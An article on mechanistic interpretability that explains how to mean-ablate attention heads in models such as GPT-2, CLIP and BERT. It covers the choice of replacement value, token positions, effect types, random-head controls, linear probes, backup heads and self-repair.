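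The gap remains when researchers ablate many components together. Li and Janson also searched for small sets of connections in GPT-2 small that could perform the task alone, keeping 1,000 of roughly 32,500 and ablating the rest. With optimal constants, the damage was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random draws. Mean-ablating a whole group of heads may therefore also overstate the group's importance.

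Resampling is also sensitive to how much the inputs vary. It did relatively little damage on a second task, in which every prompt had the same form ("The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18"). In the drink-and-gift task, the sentences came from several templates, so resampling could put a value from the middle of "had a long argument" at a position where the model was processing "found a bone", and some of the measured damage would then come from mismatched grammar.

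Two further experiments compared zero ablation with mean ablation and found very different results for the two methods. In the first, an independent researcher studied Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into separate features. One feature was active when a word appeared for the second time, and the researcher looked for the head that drove it, using 2,000 artificial sequences that each contained a repeated token. Zeroing one head in the same layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that this head drove the feature. But replacing the head's output with its mean over those sequences raised the feature's activity by 7%.

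The researcher's explanation was that zero outputs never occur in training. That is plausible, but the feature may instead depend on the part of the head's output that is constant across these sequences, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation preserves. Since every sequence contained a repetition, the mean could include a signal that a repetition had occurred, and mean ablation would then preserve some of what the feature detects. Averaging over sequences without repetitions would help to distinguish these explanations. Without that test, the result is a good reason to distrust the zero-ablation finding, but a weak reason to conclude that the head has nothing to do with the feature. The effect sizes also come from one run on one layer. In the same experiment, a different feature fell by about 30% under both methods when the researcher ablated another head.

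In the second experiment, zero and mean ablation gave similar results. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for small groups of heads that language models need for particular skills. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the five heads identified for mathematics cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6 percentage points, while mean ablation cut it by 36.3. On simple arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 points with zeroing and 55.4 with mean ablation. Both methods lowered scores on general language tests by one point. Results varied by several points between repetitions, so the slightly larger drops from zeroing may be due to chance.

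It may also result from how the heads were selected. Bair and colleagues chose them by zeroing groups of heads and looking for the largest drops in accuracy, which favours heads that do badly under zero ablation. A search by mean ablation might have found a somewhat different set of five.

The two methods would be expected to agree if these heads write little that is constant. Two of the five heads account for most of the drop, and earlier work on the same model found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The output of such heads must change with the numbers, and both methods remove that variation. Bair and colleagues also found heads in the first two layers that every kind of task seems to need. Zeroing one of them lowered the mathematics score by 81 points and made the model repeat itself endlessly on some problems. Such a head could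 be supplying a constant that later layers rely on, and mean ablation would be a good way to test this.

### Is mean ablation only a cheap substitute for resampling?

Redwood Research objects to mean ablation because it can push a model into states it never normally reaches, with unpredictable effects on its performance, and because it removes variation that the model may depend on. Both objections apply equally to zero ablation. Some researchers go further and ask whether there is any reason to use mean ablation other than to approximate resampling with less compute.

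Mean ablation doesn't take less compute than resampling, since both insert one vector and run the model once. More importantly, a random draw pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer, whereas the mean leaves it without the information. The usual example is Pythia 2.8B, a language model that had to choose which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When researchers used mean values to ablate the part of the model that seems to retrieve this fact, its accuracy was 33%, the same as guessing. With resampled values its accuracy was 0%, because these pointed to a different sport.

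The example is less decisive than it looks, because getting exactly 0% would presumably require every inserted value to come from an athlete in another sport, which is closer to counterfactual ablation. If the values were drawn from a balanced set of athletes, about a third would come from the correct sport by chance, and accuracy would also be near 33%. The difference would be that the model is confident in a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

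A better version of the argument for resampling is that what arguably matters is the average prediction over all the values the head might have had. If $f(a)$ is the prediction for a fixed input when the head has the value $a$, this average is $\mathbb{E}[f(a')]$. Mean ablation approximates it with $f(\mathbb{E}[a'])$, the prediction at the average value, and ordinary resampling approximates it with $f(a')$ for a single draw. Estimating the average over many draws takes more compute than either method, because the model has to run once for every draw.

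If $f$ is linear, the prediction at the mean equals the average prediction. Otherwise the two can differ a great deal. For example, if a head outputs either 1 or −1 and the model uses only the square of that output, the sign doesn't matter. Only the average prediction correctly shows this.

Averaging the predictions also removes much of the spoofing. In the classifier that is 99% certain, each draw gives a confident answer, and half of these answers are wrong. Averaging the damage from each draw gives 2.25. Averaging the predictions first gives 50% for each label and damage of 0.64, the same as for mean ablation. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the researcher averages before or after scoring, which is easy to omit from a description of the method.

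The two methods are also the ends of a range. Suppose the replacement is the average of $N$ randomly drawn outputs. In a linear readout with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is then

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

A mean over one draw gives $2\sigma^2$, the same as resampling, and a mean over 100 draws gives a figure within 1% of that for the true mean. A mean over a handful of inputs therefore behaves partly like a random draw. Researchers who re-examined the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified saw a similar effect. When they ablated everything outside that group, the group appeared to perform the task better as they used more sentences to compute the means. They suspected that means over very few sentences had been pushing the model towards particular wrong names.

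Resampling can also show that a model normally relies on a head when mean ablation doesn't. For example, a model might have a backup component that takes over whenever a head's output is close to 0. If the head normally writes 1 or −1, with a mean of 0, mean ablation activates the backup and the predictions don't change. Resampling replaces the output with a random draw of 1 or −1, so the backup stays inactive and half the predictions are wrong.

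Where the readout is close to linear, as it is for a late head's direct effect on CLIP's scores, mean ablation gives the same answer as averaging over many resampled values, but in a single run and without the noise of individual draws. Where later layers recompute their outputs from the replaced value, averaging the predictions over many resampled values is the better test if the researcher has enough compute, and mean ablation is a reasonable first pass. A large disagreement between the two shows that the model responds to the head in a strongly nonlinear way.

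| Replacement | Question it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the head writes nothing at all? | It also removes a constant that later layers may rely on |
| Counterfactual value | Does the head carry the feature that differs between two matched inputs? | Close matches are hard to construct, and whatever the two inputs share remains |
| Noise | How much disturbance of this component can the prediction tolerate? | The result may reflect the size of the noise more than what the component carries |
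| Mean over the reference dataset | Do predictions depend on how the head's output varies across the dataset? | The head may never write its mean, and signals common to the whole dataset survive |
| Mean over altered inputs | Do predictions depend on what the altered inputs lack, or on how the head's output varies? | The alteration may remove more or less than the researcher intended |
| Resampled value | Does it matter that the head's value comes from this particular input? | The value carries misleading information about another input |
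| Optimal constant | How closely could the model match its original predictions with no information from this head? | The search takes training and may bring unused mechanisms into play |

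## Running the test: data, positions, effects and controls

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) compared zero, mean and resample ablation throughout the training of a small language model with two layers of eight heads each. The three methods gave curves of much the same shape for nearly every head, so they used mean ablation by default. A researcher who has chosen the mean as the replacement value still has to choose the data, the token positions, the kind of effect, the measure and the controls, and a mistake in any of these can produce a convincing but wrong result.

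For a single head, the test looks like this:

```
# z(x, j) is the head's vector at token position j on input x

# Compute the means on the reference dataset
s = length of the shortest reference input
for each position j before s:
    mean[j] = average of z(x, j) over the reference inputs
mean[s and later] = average of z(x, j) over all inputs and all j >= s

# Measure the total effect on the test inputs
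for each test input x:
    y_original = model(x)
    y_ablated  = model(x), inserting mean[j] for z(x, j) at every j
    record the change in the margin, the label and the whole output

# Check and compare
confirm that the head's value was mean[j] throughout each ablated run
repeat the measurement for at least 10 random sets of heads,
    taking as many heads from each layer as in the tested set
```

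### The reference dataset

A study of gender should give women and men equal weight in the mean, which otherwise sits closer to the larger group's values. If the dataset contains more men, the researcher could discard some until the numbers match, but it wastes less data to average each group separately and take the midpoint:

$$\bar{c} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\bar{c}_{\text{women}} + \bar{c}_{\text{men}}\bigr).$$

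This doesn't make up for a small group. A mean over ten women stays noisy however many men the dataset contains.

A single mean for all occupations also removes what the head contributes about the occupation. To keep that contribution, one can compute a mean for each occupation, again giving women and men equal weight, and insert the doctors' mean on photographs of doctors. The head's output is then typical for a doctor but carries no information about the gender of the doctor in the photograph. But choosing the right mean requires knowing the correct answer, and inserting it gives the model a hint. The method therefore suits a study of group gaps among doctors, but it would inflate accuracy.

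The reference inputs can also serve as the test inputs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured the model's loss on the same dataset that supplied the means. No labels enter the mean, so this is less risky than it sounds, but each input then contributes to its own replacement. In a linear readout with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change for a mean over $N$ inputs is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) \text{ on the reference inputs,} \qquad \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right) \text{ on new ones.}$$

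With 25 inputs the two figures are $0.96\,\sigma^2$ and $1.04\,\sigma^2$, and with thousands the difference is negligible. To check whether the reference dataset is large enough, one can split it in half at random, compute a mean from each half, and run the test with each mean. If the results differ noticeably, the dataset is too small.

### One mean per position, or one for all?

A head writes a vector at every token position, so the researcher can compute a separate mean for each position or one mean across all positions. Separate means work well when each position has a fixed role. In prompts like "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", the last two digits of the first year are always at the same position, and the mean for that position preserves what the head typically writes there. In ordinary text, any token could be at the 37th position, so a separate mean for that position has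 little purpose.

Separate means can also fail at the ends of long prompts. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 samples from a dataset with prompts of different lengths, so fewer prompts reached the later positions. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's value. The formula for reference inputs then gives an average squared change of zero, because $N = 1$. The ablation changes nothing at that position on the longest prompt, and on any other input of that length it inserts information about the longest prompt.

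Their fix is to use separate means only for positions before the point where the shortest prompt ends. From there on, they pool the values from all prompts and positions into one mean. This blurs differences between late positions, but the mean no longer identifies a prompt. Before running the test, the researcher should count how many inputs reach each position. An effect that shrinks steadily towards the ends of the longest prompts is a sign that the means there come from too few inputs.

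The first position needs separate treatment. Many language models start every input with the same marker, and a head's output at that marker can't depend on the text that follows. The head's mean output there therefore equals its normal output, so replacing it with a mean computed for that position alone changes nothing. A mean pooled over all positions would instead replace it with an average taken from ordinary words. This could do damage unrelated to the input, because heads often attend to the marker when nothing else in the text stands out. When Li and Janson used one constant for all positions, they left the head's output at the marker unchanged. They also excluded the first few positions from the mean they used to start their search, since outputs at early positions can be unusual.

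### Where to cut

In mean ablation, the researcher can insert the mean before or after the head multiplies its short vector $z$ (the weighted average of value vectors) by the output matrix $W_O$. The result is the same because the average of $W_O z$ is $W_O$ times the average of $z$. Inserting the mean before the matrix takes less memory (in GPT-2 small, 64 numbers per position instead of 768). The choice matters for optimal ablation, where the researcher searches for the replacement. Li and Janson searched for the short vector because a constant inserted after the matrix could write in directions that the head can't.

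Intervening even earlier, at the value vectors, can alter heads other than the one being tested, because in many recent language models several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen-2.5-7B, for instance, has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so replacing one set of values alters seven heads.

The researcher must also choose the positions where the head's output is replaced. For the direct effect on a single prediction, only the position that produces the prediction matters (the class token in CLIP, or the last token of a prompt), because the vectors at other positions are not part of the final sum. For the total effect, other positions matter too, because later heads can move information from them to the position that produces the prediction.

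It is easy to ablate too few positions during text generation, because a language model writes one token at a time and all the heads run again at each new position. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested whether zeroing suspected heads makes two language models less biased, and found that masking them only at the last position of the prompt removed almost nothing. That mask acts only while the model chooses its first token, and the heads work normally for the rest of the answer. Alam therefore masked the heads at every step of generation. A head that seems irrelevant when ablated at one position is worth testing again at all positions.

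### Direct, indirect and total effects

The researcher can measure the direct effect by changing only the final sum, but must rerun the later layers to measure the total effect. The indirect effect covers only the routes through later components. To measure it, the researcher inserts the mean, reruns the later layers, and then replaces the mean with the head's original output in the final sum.

Gould and colleagues measured all three for one head in the language model Pythia-1.4B. The head is a "successor head", which raises the score of "Tuesday" when given "Monday" and the score of "2" when given "1". They took 128 random 512-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found the points where ablating the head made the model worse at predicting the next token. They sorted these points by what the head was doing there. The percentages below are the share of the total increase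 in loss that came from points where the next token was the successor of a token the head attended to.

| Effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Each percentage is a share of a different total, so the direct and indirect figures don't add up to the total effect. They also can't show which effect is larger, because 6.5% of a large increase in loss can exceed 38.2% of a small one. Gould and colleagues conclude that the direct effect is the largest, which can only be checked by comparing the increases themselves.

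The head's role looks different depending on whether one measures its direct effect or its indirect effect through later components. Its main role in the direct effect seems to be counting ordered sequences. In the indirect effect, successors account for a smaller share than predicting some larger item in a sequence (12%) or copying an earlier token (9%). A researcher who measured only the indirect effect would probably not have called it a successor head.

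The names are also easy to mix up. The main text of *Successor Heads* uses "direct effect" for the procedure that its appendix defines as the indirect effect. A report of an ablation should therefore name the effect and state which components recomputed their outputs.

Direct effects are good for screening many heads, since one forward pass supplies the terms for all of them. But they don't measure how an early head affects the output through the inputs of later heads. Only the total effect shows whether the model would answer differently with the head ablated.

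Path patching measures the effect of attention heads along one particular route. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues suspected that a group of first-layer heads helped a second-layer head match brackets. They mean-ablated the whole group, saved the second-layer head's resulting output, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run. Any change in the predictions had to come from the group's influence on that one head, rather than from anything else the first-layer heads do.

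### One head or several

Two heads may carry the same information, so testing each alone can miss their combined effect. Suppose CLIP scores "nurse" above "doctor" by a margin of 5 on a photograph, and two heads each contribute 3 more to that margin than they do on average. Mean-ablating either head reduces the margin to 2, and the label stays "nurse". Mean-ablating both reduces it to −1, and the label changes to "doctor".

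Even in a linear readout, the squared changes of two heads don't simply add. If the heads contribute $s_1$ and $s_2$, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the average squared change from ablating both is

$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2).$$

If two heads each have a variance of 1 and always write the same thing, this comes to 4, twice the sum of their separate effects. If they always write opposite things, it is 0, although each head looks important when ablated alone.

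Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found a pair of this kind. Their model had two induction heads, which continue a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the text. To track this ability during training, they compared how well the model predicted the 500th token of a passage with how well it predicted the 50th. When they ablated the head that developed first, the ability appeared when the second one formed, several thousand training steps later. This score doesn't separate the two heads' contributions in the intact model, so it could only show that they had developed separately when the heads were ablated one at a time.

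A researcher can't test every combination of heads. The vision encoder of ViT-L-14 has 384 heads and therefore 73,536 pairs, even before counting larger groups. The usual compromise is to ablate each suspected head alone, then all of them together, and perhaps add them one by one in order of their individual effects. Park and colleagues tested only whole groups, zeroing between five and ten heads at a time, which can't show whether all of the heads in a group mattered or only one.

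### What to measure

When a model chooses between two answers, the most informative measure is usually the margin, which is the difference between the answers' scores (in language models, the logit difference). It shows small changes and their direction. Accuracy and differences between groups in predicted labels are closer to what users experience, but they change only when a margin crosses zero.

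This can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, CLIP scores four photographs of doctors, and the researcher ablates one head. A positive margin means that CLIP labels the photograph "nurse".

| Photograph | Margin before | Margin after | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 5 | 2 | nurse | nurse |
| Woman 2 | 4 | 1 | nurse | nurse |
| Man 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | nurse | doctor |
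| Man 2 | −3 | −2 | doctor | doctor |

Before the ablation, CLIP labels both women and one of the two men "nurse", a gap of 50 percentage points. Afterwards it labels both women and neither man "nurse", a gap of 100 points. But the difference between the women's average margin and the men's falls from 5.75 to 2.75, so the head did push women towards "nurse" more strongly than men. The gap in labels still widens because one man was close to the threshold and the women were not. Accuracy also rises, from one correct label to two.

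With real models, a thresholded measure can miss a change. In one of Alam's tests, a language model answered 100 questions that asked it to choose between two social groups. Zeroing the suspected heads changed none of the 100 verdicts on whether the answer was fair, but the average length of the answers more than doubled, from 19.2 to 44.8 tokens.

A divergence between the original and ablated outputs detects any change in the predicted probabilities, including those of answers the researcher wasn't considering. Li and Janson prefer it to scoring against the correct labels, partly because it needs less data. The original model gives a probability for every possible next word, not just the one that actually appears in the text. The two measures can also give different results about a component's importance. If a component adds noise that changes individual predictions without making them better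 or worse on average, removing it produces a divergence but doesn't change the score against the labels.

However, divergence doesn't show whether an ablation made the model better or worse. The original model's divergence from itself is zero, so no ablation can score lower, and removing a harmful head raises divergence just as removing a helpful one does. To tell the two apart, the researcher also needs the labels.

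Averages hide effects that occur on only a few inputs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues mean-ablated each head in their small model over 100,000 samples of text and, to find out what the head did, picked out the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. For the bracket-matching head, 98% of these tokens closed a bracket, a quotation or something similar. Such tokens are a small part of ordinary text, so the average loss would have given little idea of how specialised the head was. A study of bias can likewise list the photographs or prompts with the largest changes.

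### Did the replacement happen?

If a programming error stops the ablation from running, the statistics can look the same as those for a head that doesn't matter. Researchers usually intervene through hooks, which are pieces of code that intercept a component's output during the forward pass. Alam had to discard two runs because the hooks weren't working. In the first, another step of the analysis had detached them. In the second, the function that checked the intervention had switched it off before the model began generating text.

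After the first failure, Alam required a divergence of at least 0.0001 in the next-token probabilities and a visible difference in the generated text before every run. After the second, the code also checked periodically during generation that the mask was still active. For mean ablation, requiring a change in the output can be too strict, because replacing a head's output with its mean may have no effect if that output hardly varies. It is safer to read the head's value back during the run and compare it with the intended mean. Another useful test is to insert an enormous vector in the same place, which should severely disrupt the model's output if anything downstream reads it. Inserting the head's own original value should change nothing.

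The researcher also needs to know how much the model's answers vary without ablation. Alam had the models always choose the most probable next token, and 24 of 24 repeated answers were identical. Park and colleagues drew each token at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities, as is common with reasoning models, so even an unchanged model would solve a slightly different set of problems each time. Repeating the unablated run several times shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

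### Random heads and fresh data

An ablation may change the predictions simply because it disturbs the model, and the only way to tell is to compare it with other ablations. Park and colleagues found that disabling the reasoning heads raised their 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%. But disabling a group of heads associated with the original model also raised it to 53.3%, and disabling heads associated with trivia questions raised it to 50.0%, so the improvement doesn't seem specific to the reasoning heads. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, disabling the trivia heads cut the scores on all four tests to zero, which makes the effect of disabling the reasoning heads there look modest.

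Those groups came from other tasks, so they weren't random, and they may have been at different depths. A layer-matched random control removes the difference in depth by replacing each tested head with a random one from the same layer. Depth matters because a change in an early layer passes through more components than a change in a late one, and because heads in different layers write vectors of different sizes. Groups of heads with different spreads of layers therefore need separate control sets.

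One random set isn't enough, since sets can differ a great deal from one another (Alam's random sets moved the measured bias in both directions). With $B$ random sets, of which $b$ have an effect at least as large as the tested heads, a standard estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

Ten sets are a reasonable minimum for seeing the spread, but they can't produce a $p$ below 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Running that many takes almost no compute for direct effects, but it can take a lot for total effects on long generated answers, and the researcher may then have to report only the range.

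Random sets don't correct for the way the tested heads were chosen. Suppose none of the 384 heads in ViT-L-14's vision encoder has any effect, so the measurements contain only noise. The largest of the 384 measured effects will still typically be about three standard errors above zero. Testing that head again on the same photographs would repeat the noise and appear to confirm the effect, whereas on new photographs the effect should vanish. The researcher should therefore pick heads on one part of the data and test them on another. Alam used 60 questions for selection and 80 for testing, and made sure that no combination of social groups and trait appeared in both.

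Separate data doesn't help if the measure is faulty. Alam points out that a study using the same fairness judge to choose the heads and evaluate the ablation repeats the judge's mistakes in both stages. If the judge tends to rate long answers as fair, the study may select heads that affect length, and ablating them may then appear to reduce bias on any set of questions. Scoring the final test with a second, independently designed measure guards against this.

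## Reading a change, or no change, in predictions

Suppose a researcher mean-ablates one of CLIP's heads, and many more labels change than after ablating random heads from the same layer. This suggests that the head's output varied across these photographs and that the model's predictions depended on the variation. The result does not justify calling it a gender head, because mean ablation does not test what that name implies: that the head encodes gender, that it computes a person's gender rather than copying the information from elsewhere, and perhaps that no other head supplies it.

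### When the mean itself changes the answer

Even the narrow conclusion can be wrong if the model reacts badly to the mean, as it does when it uses only the square of a head's output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a tiny network that shows how an unfamiliar value can mislead a researcher. It takes a vector of four numbers $(a, b, c, d)$ and computes the score

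$$\max(0,\,0.75a+0.25b+0.5d-0.5)+\max(0,\,b-0.5)+\max(0,\,a+b-c-d).$$

A score above zero means class A. Inputs from class A produce either (1, 0, 1, 0), which scores 0.25, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which scores 0.5, and inputs from class B score zero. Grant and colleagues added the average difference between the classes to the class B vectors, and the network then assigned them to class A. For one of these vectors, the whole score came from the third term, which is zero for every real input. Its changed prediction therefore does not confirm, as it seemed to, how the network recognises class A in real inputs.

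The same network stops recognising class A under mean ablation, because the mean of the two class A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a score of zero. Inserting either of the two original vectors on every input would leave all the class A labels correct, so this failure doesn't show that the network depends on which of the two it receives. A researcher can run the same check on a real head by inserting a few of its actual outputs as constants, one at a time.

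Unfamiliar values are common in practice. Grant and colleagues examined three kinds of intervention on trained models, none of them head ablation, and all three produced vectors outside the usual range. They point out that an unusual vector is often harmless because the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. But they show that an intervention can leave the answer unchanged in one context and alter it in another, so an ablation that looks harmless on the test inputs may not be harmless on others.

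### Gender, or something that goes with it?

A head that responds to hair or clothing can pass the same test as one that responds to gender. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of women and men, with 80% of the women and 20% of the men having long hair. One head might add 2 to the margin for "nurse" when the person has long hair and nothing otherwise, while another head responds only to gender.

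| Photograph | Hair head adds | Gender head adds |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with long hair | 2 | 1.6 |
| Woman with short hair | 0 | 1.6 |
| Man with long hair | 2 | 0.4 |
| Man with short hair | 0 | 0.4 |

Both heads add 1.6 on average for women and 0.4 for men, and both have an overall mean of 1. Mean-ablating either head therefore narrows the difference between the women's and men's average margins by 1.2. A researcher who looked only at these averages couldn't tell the heads apart.

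Comparing women with long and short hair would separate gender from hair length. But the photographs of women and men may also differ in clothing, make-up, pose, background and camera distance, among other things. Splitting the dataset by all of these requires labels for each, and some combinations may hardly occur.

Matched inputs that differ in only one attribute work better. Editing only a person's gender changes the gender head's output by 1.2, and editing only the hair changes the hair head's output by 2. In each case, the other head's output stays the same. Such edits are hard to make, since software that changes the apparent gender of a face may also lengthen the hair.

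Text is easier to match. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of statements in which the false version took its ending from another fact of the same kind, so a component that distinguished the two couldn't be responding to the topic or the phrasing.

Whether the distinction matters depends on the claim. If CLIP labels more women as nurses because of their hair, the gap between groups is just as real. But a researcher who names the head after gender will wrongly expect it to behave the same way on photographs where hair and gender are not correlated. Alam warned that the same mistake can arise in language models, where a head that changes the length of an answer may look like one that changes its fairness.

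A head may also serve several functions. Kadem and Zheng describe work on a four-layer transformer in which a single head's function depended on the context. Mean ablation removes the variation related to all of a head's functions at once. If a head carries information about both gender and uniforms, the ablation can't show which loss changed a doctor's label.

### Computing the information or passing it on

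Attention heads mainly move information between tokens, so a head that carries gender information may only have copied it. Suppose an MLP in layer 10 of a vision transformer detects that a group of patches shows a woman and writes this into the residual stream. A head in layer 20 then attends to those patches and copies the result to the class token. Mean-ablating that head could change as many labels as if the head had computed gender itself.

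Finding where the computation happens requires examining the head's inputs. One option is to ablate earlier components and check whether the head's output still differs between matched photographs of women and men. Another is to fix the attention weights at typical values. The head's output is then a fixed linear function of its input vectors, so any remaining difference must already have been present in those vectors. If the difference disappears, which patches the head attended to was an important part of the computation.

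A head can also have a large effect without being the only source of the information. Ahmad and colleagues picked out the one or two neurons in each of four language models that mattered most when the model judged whether a statement was true. They then replaced those neurons' values with the ones from the opposite statement. This lowered the models' average margin for the right answer by 53% to 57%. The models still favoured the right answer on average, even though these neurons now pushed towards the wrong one, so much of the information must have come from elsewhere.

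Kadem and Zheng similarly distinguish necessity from sufficiency. Ablating a head tests whether it is necessary when the model's other components are intact. To test whether it is sufficient, a researcher would have to keep the head and remove the same information from the other components. If the predictions change in both tests, the head contributes to the answer but can't produce it alone.

### Information that is present but unused

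A common way to find out what a head's output contains is to train a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as gender, from the model's internal vectors. If it predicts gender well on new photographs, the vectors contain information that goes with gender. (The proxy problem applies here too, since a probe can learn to use hair.)

A probe's success may also reflect what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in 2019 called a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model would not be expected to represent these labels, so a probe that predicted them well had memorised them. A probe is more convincing if it does much better on the real property than on the control task.

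Even then, a probe can't show that the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from the model's final vectors and measuring how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to find the property, removed the directions the classifier used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

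Removing directions can do damage regardless of what they contain, so the experiment included a control that removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before either removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from guessing the commonest label | Words correct after removing the property | Words correct after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
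| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows show information that is present but unused. A probe could find phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing that information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Removing part-of-speech information harmed predictions badly, far more than the random control did, which is good evidence that the model used it.

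The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, although removing them caused the largest drop. Their removal took out 738 of the vectors' 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions caused nearly as large a drop.

These predictions were also unusually easy, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was about 57% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. The effects are small, but they show that information can be useless on one kind of input and slightly useful on another.

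Amnesic probing removes one property from a layer's whole output, whereas mean ablation removes all variation from one head's output. A probe can predict gender almost perfectly from a head's output even when mean-ablating that head doesn't change the model's predictions. Later components might not use the directions that encode gender, or other heads might supply the same information.

A researcher could also combine the two methods by removing only the gender-predicting directions from a suspected head's output. If this has about the same effect as mean ablation, the gender-related part of the output probably explains most of mean ablation's effect.

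Elazar and colleagues also tried to check whether they had removed only the property they meant to. They gave the model the correct label for the missing property and trained its final layer to use it. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing property was enough to explain the damage. With grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests the procedure had also removed other useful information. A full recovery is less informative than a partial one, since the trained layer may have found another way to make up for what was lost.

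### When ablation changes nothing

An unchanged prediction can mean that the model doesn't use the head's information, but the researcher should first rule out several other causes, some of which are easy to check. If the head's output hardly varies on the dataset, the mean is almost the same as the value it replaces, so the researcher should measure the variance and try more varied inputs. If the metric counts only labels, the margin may have shrunk without crossing zero.

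A duplicate head is harder to detect. Suppose two identical heads each write 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". Both answers are equally common, so each head's mean is 0. A later component adds the two values and passes on only the sign of the sum, which decides the answer.

| Heads ablated | Sum when the answer is "yes" | Sum when the answer is "no" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
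| Neither | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| Only one | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Ablating either head alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both reduces the model to chance accuracy. A more sensitive measure of the final output wouldn't reveal either head's contribution, because the later component discards the size of the sum. If the model used the sum itself as its margin, ablating one head would halve that margin. A researcher who tested every head separately would conclude that neither matters, although together they supply the entire answer.

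Besides ablating both heads, the researcher can reverse and exaggerate one head's signal. If one head writes −3 instead of 1, the sum changes from 2 to −2 and the answer flips. Such extreme values can disrupt a model in other ways, so a changed answer doesn't prove that later components use the signal. But if the exaggerated signal doesn't change the answer across a range of inputs, later components probably don't use it.

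Backup heads are a related problem, because they contribute more when another head is missing. The best-known examples are in GPT-2 small, where they back up three heads that Wang and colleagues found copy the correct name in sentences about giving someone a drink or a gift. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin between the correct name and the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

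To check that the backups had made up for the loss, Gong and colleagues ablated the three heads again while holding the backups' outputs at their original values. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This experiment also distinguishes a backup from a duplicate. A duplicate's output stays the same when the head it duplicates is ablated, so holding that output fixed makes no difference.

They also devised a way to search for backups. Let $S$ be the set of heads already under suspicion and $u$ another head. The score for $u$ is

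$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ after ablating } S \;-\; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ alone}.$$

In the example with two identical heads, ablating the second has no effect while the first is working but halves the number of correct answers once the first has been ablated, so the second gets a high score. Ablating an irrelevant head has no effect in either case, so that head scores zero. Gong and colleagues prove that we can't always distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant head by measuring single heads in the intact model.

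In GPT-2 small, the score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the original three, lowered the score's figure to 40%, so the score depended on which heads were missing and not just on how badly the model was disturbed.

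The search also takes fairly little compute, because starting from one suspected head in ViT-L-14 leaves 383 others to test rather than all 73,536 pairs. But two identical heads that each appear irrelevant wouldn't provide that first suspect, though a probe or a large direct effect might. The score was also only weakly related to the measured repair in 12 further tests, some on the same task and some on another. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged about 0.12.

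### How large is self-repair?

Self-repair is when later components compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues first reported it in GPT-2 small in 2022 and suggested that dropout might be the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the rest could learn to work without them.

McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in 2023 in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one entire attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the model's preferred answer. A layer that contributed 1 point directly would therefore appear to contribute only about 0.3 when ablated.

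Sometimes a later attention layer compensated by contributing more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally reduced the preferred answer's score, also compensated by reducing it less.

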